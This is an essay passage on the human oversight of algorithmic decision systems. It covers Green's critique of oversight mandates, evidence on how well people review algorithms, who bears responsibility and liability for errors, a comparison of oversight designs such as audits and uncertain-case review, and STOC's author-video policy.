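Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 paper, Green reviewed 41 such policies from around the world and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems by making them look safe. An agency that would otherwise have to defend a risky algorithm can point to the official who signs off each decision.

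Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that organisations often adopt a system because it is supposed to judge better than human experts, then appoint those experts to oversee it. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

Some experiments support Green's claim that people are poor overseers. Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how criminal defendants would behave. Even when these people could see an algorithm's risk score, they did worse than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score was. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from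 one designed to be fair.

Sterz and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a 2020 study, in which Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a US hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some children, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff knew what the caller had alleged, while the score used only administrative records.

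These results are compatible because the hotline staff had information that the score lacked, while discrimination is very hard to detect from one application at a time. Green's first claim therefore seems too general, though it will probably hold for many systems that judge as well as their overseers from the same evidence.

It is harder to test whether the rules legitimise bad systems, because that depends on what institutions would do without the rules. If an agency would abandon a bad system that it could not present as supervised, the rules help keep that system in use. But if the agency would use the system anyway, dropping the rules would remove the one person who could stop a wrong decision. Sterz and colleagues reply that the mixed evidence is a reason to work out when oversight is effective, not to dismiss it.

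An institution could apply Green's remedy without settling this. It would have to show that people can oversee a system in the proposed way before relying on them to do so. A hospital could run the system for a few months, count how often reviewers corrected its errors and how often they wrongly overrode it, and publish the results. If the reviewers made decisions worse, the hospital would have to find another safeguard or give up the system.

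### Blame without control

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful to an institution as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator who had little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and its makers.

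Sterz and colleagues provide a way to tell when such blame is unfair. They hold that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they can affect it, know enough about the situation and have control over their own actions. A radiologist who has to approve 1,000 readings in an eight-hour shift has less than 30 seconds for each. That is rarely enough to find a subtle error, so much of the responsibility for missed cancers belongs to whoever set the workload.

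The law may still hold the doctor responsible. El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, think that if a system wrongly indicates that an examination is complete and the doctor misses a disease, the doctor probably remains responsible, because the system only assists. They also report that US clinicians must now make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce bias from algorithms. This is hard for a doctor who sees one patient at a time, as the system that measured illness by cost shows.

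Manufacturers could instead accept liability. El‐Sayed and colleagues expect this to become more common as systems act with less human review, and suggest that manufacturers could buy malpractice insurance. They give the example of Digital Diagnostics, whose LumineticsCore system screens for diabetic eye disease on its own. Manufacturer liability puts the cost of errors on the company best able to fix them, but it fits less well when a doctor has overruled the system's correct answer.

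Sweden and New Zealand have no-fault schemes, which compensate patients without establishing that any individual was to blame. A patient whose cancer was missed does not have to prove whether the radiologist or the system was at fault. These schemes do not by themselves give anyone a reason to prevent the next error, so they need a separate way to report and investigate mistakes.

### Comparing ways to organise oversight

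Checking every answer after the system has given it is only one way to organise oversight. The main alternatives catch different errors.

| Design | Catches best | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent first reading | Errors that the person does not share | Errors that both make | A full human reading of every case |
| Review of uncertain cases only | Errors where the system has doubts | Confident errors | Human time on some cases |
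| Blind audit against outcomes | Common errors and gradual decline | Rare errors | Follow-up of a random sample |
| Planted test cases | Inattentive reviewers | Kinds of error that nobody planted | Preparing the cases and keeping them out of real records |
| Second system that points out flaws | Slips and contradictions | Mistakes that both systems learned | Computing and false alarms |
| Supervising the system's record | Patterns across many cases | One-off errors | Good data and authority to suspend the system |

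An independent first reading gives more protection than asking people to answer first and then revise, because a third reader can settle the disagreements. Suppose the system and a radiologist each get 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and the third reader is right on 80 percent of the disagreements. If the first two readers' errors are independent, they share only two or three errors, and about 21 remain after the third reading. If they share 25 errors, 35 remain. Either result is better than 50, but the hospital saves no reading time.

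Reviewing only uncertain cases saves most of that time. Suppose the system marks 200 cases as uncertain, and these include 30 of its 50 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40 percent of errors and wrongly overrules 3 percent of right answers would fix 12 errors and add about 5, leaving 43, compared with about 58 when the same reviewer checked everything. The reviewer may well make more wrong overrides on difficult cases, but the review would still reduce errors as long as the reviewer overruled fewer than about 7 percent of the right answers among them.

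Sterz and colleagues describe a more precise version called conformal prediction. The system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least, say, 95 percent probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people and system together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. The Swedish mammography trial also divided cases by risk, but its radiologists read every mammogram. Without that protection, the 20 confident errors in the example would reach patients without a person having checked them.

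An audit can look for errors. Auditors would judge a random sample of cases without knowing the system's answers, then compare both sets of answers with biopsies or later scans. The sample has to include spots that the system dismissed. Audits are poor at finding rare errors. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one example of an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, auditors would need to check about 3,000 cases. Audits also usually find errors too late to help the patients in the sample.

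Planted cases test the reviewer rather than the system. Airport security software, for example, adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to test staff. A hospital could use planted errors to estimate $c$, but only roughly. If a reviewer caught 20 of 50, the confidence interval would run from about 28 to 54 percent. The hospital would have to measure wrong overrides separately, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practice on a system's mistakes can help people recognise them later.

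A second system can check every case cheaply. In a 2024 study by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms. The traffic light that helped doctors in Pakistan relied on the same idea. A checker can make the same mistakes as the system it checks, so a hospital should choose one partly for how much its mistakes differ from the system's.

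People who supervise the system's record look at error rates by hospital, scanner and patient group, and at how often doctors overrule the system. Only this design would be likely to reveal the implant error in the earlier example. The overseer also needs less skill, because they don't have to read scans better than the system does. But they need the power to change or suspend the system, and a hospital that has dismissed most of its radiologists may no longer be able to use that power.

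When a system judges as well as its reviewers, monitoring its record and auditing a random sample of its answers seem more useful than having a person check every answer. Individual review still makes sense for appeals, uncertain cases, and cases where the reviewer has information the system lacks.

### A conference that tests its authors' understanding

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a different problem with human oversight. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The organisers worry that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own results.

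STOC therefore requires a video with every paper for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but a human author has to give it. The paper must still contain every proof. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

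The other rules make people answerable for the work. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the submission, and it limits each author to five papers. STOC also asks authors to disclose substantial use of AI. Reviewers may use AI to check proofs but remain responsible for their decisions. The committee received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

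The video tests understanding separately from correctness. A proof can be correct even if its author does not understand it, and AI can help reviewers check it. Someone still has to explain why the result matters and what to study next, which is a large part of what a conference is for. The test also takes fairly little of the committee's time. Watching every video once would take about 560 to 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 members.

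A recorded talk is not a very secure test, because an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. The rule could also punish authors who understand their work but present it badly. STOC describes all these policies as experiments. It is too early to tell whether the videos help, because authors will not hear STOC's decisions until February 2027.

Live questions would be harder to prepare for, and other professions could use them on a sample of cases. After a tax adviser approved the advice to Anna, for example, a senior colleague might ask what would happen if her sale fell through. An adviser who had checked only the two dates she proposed would have trouble answering.
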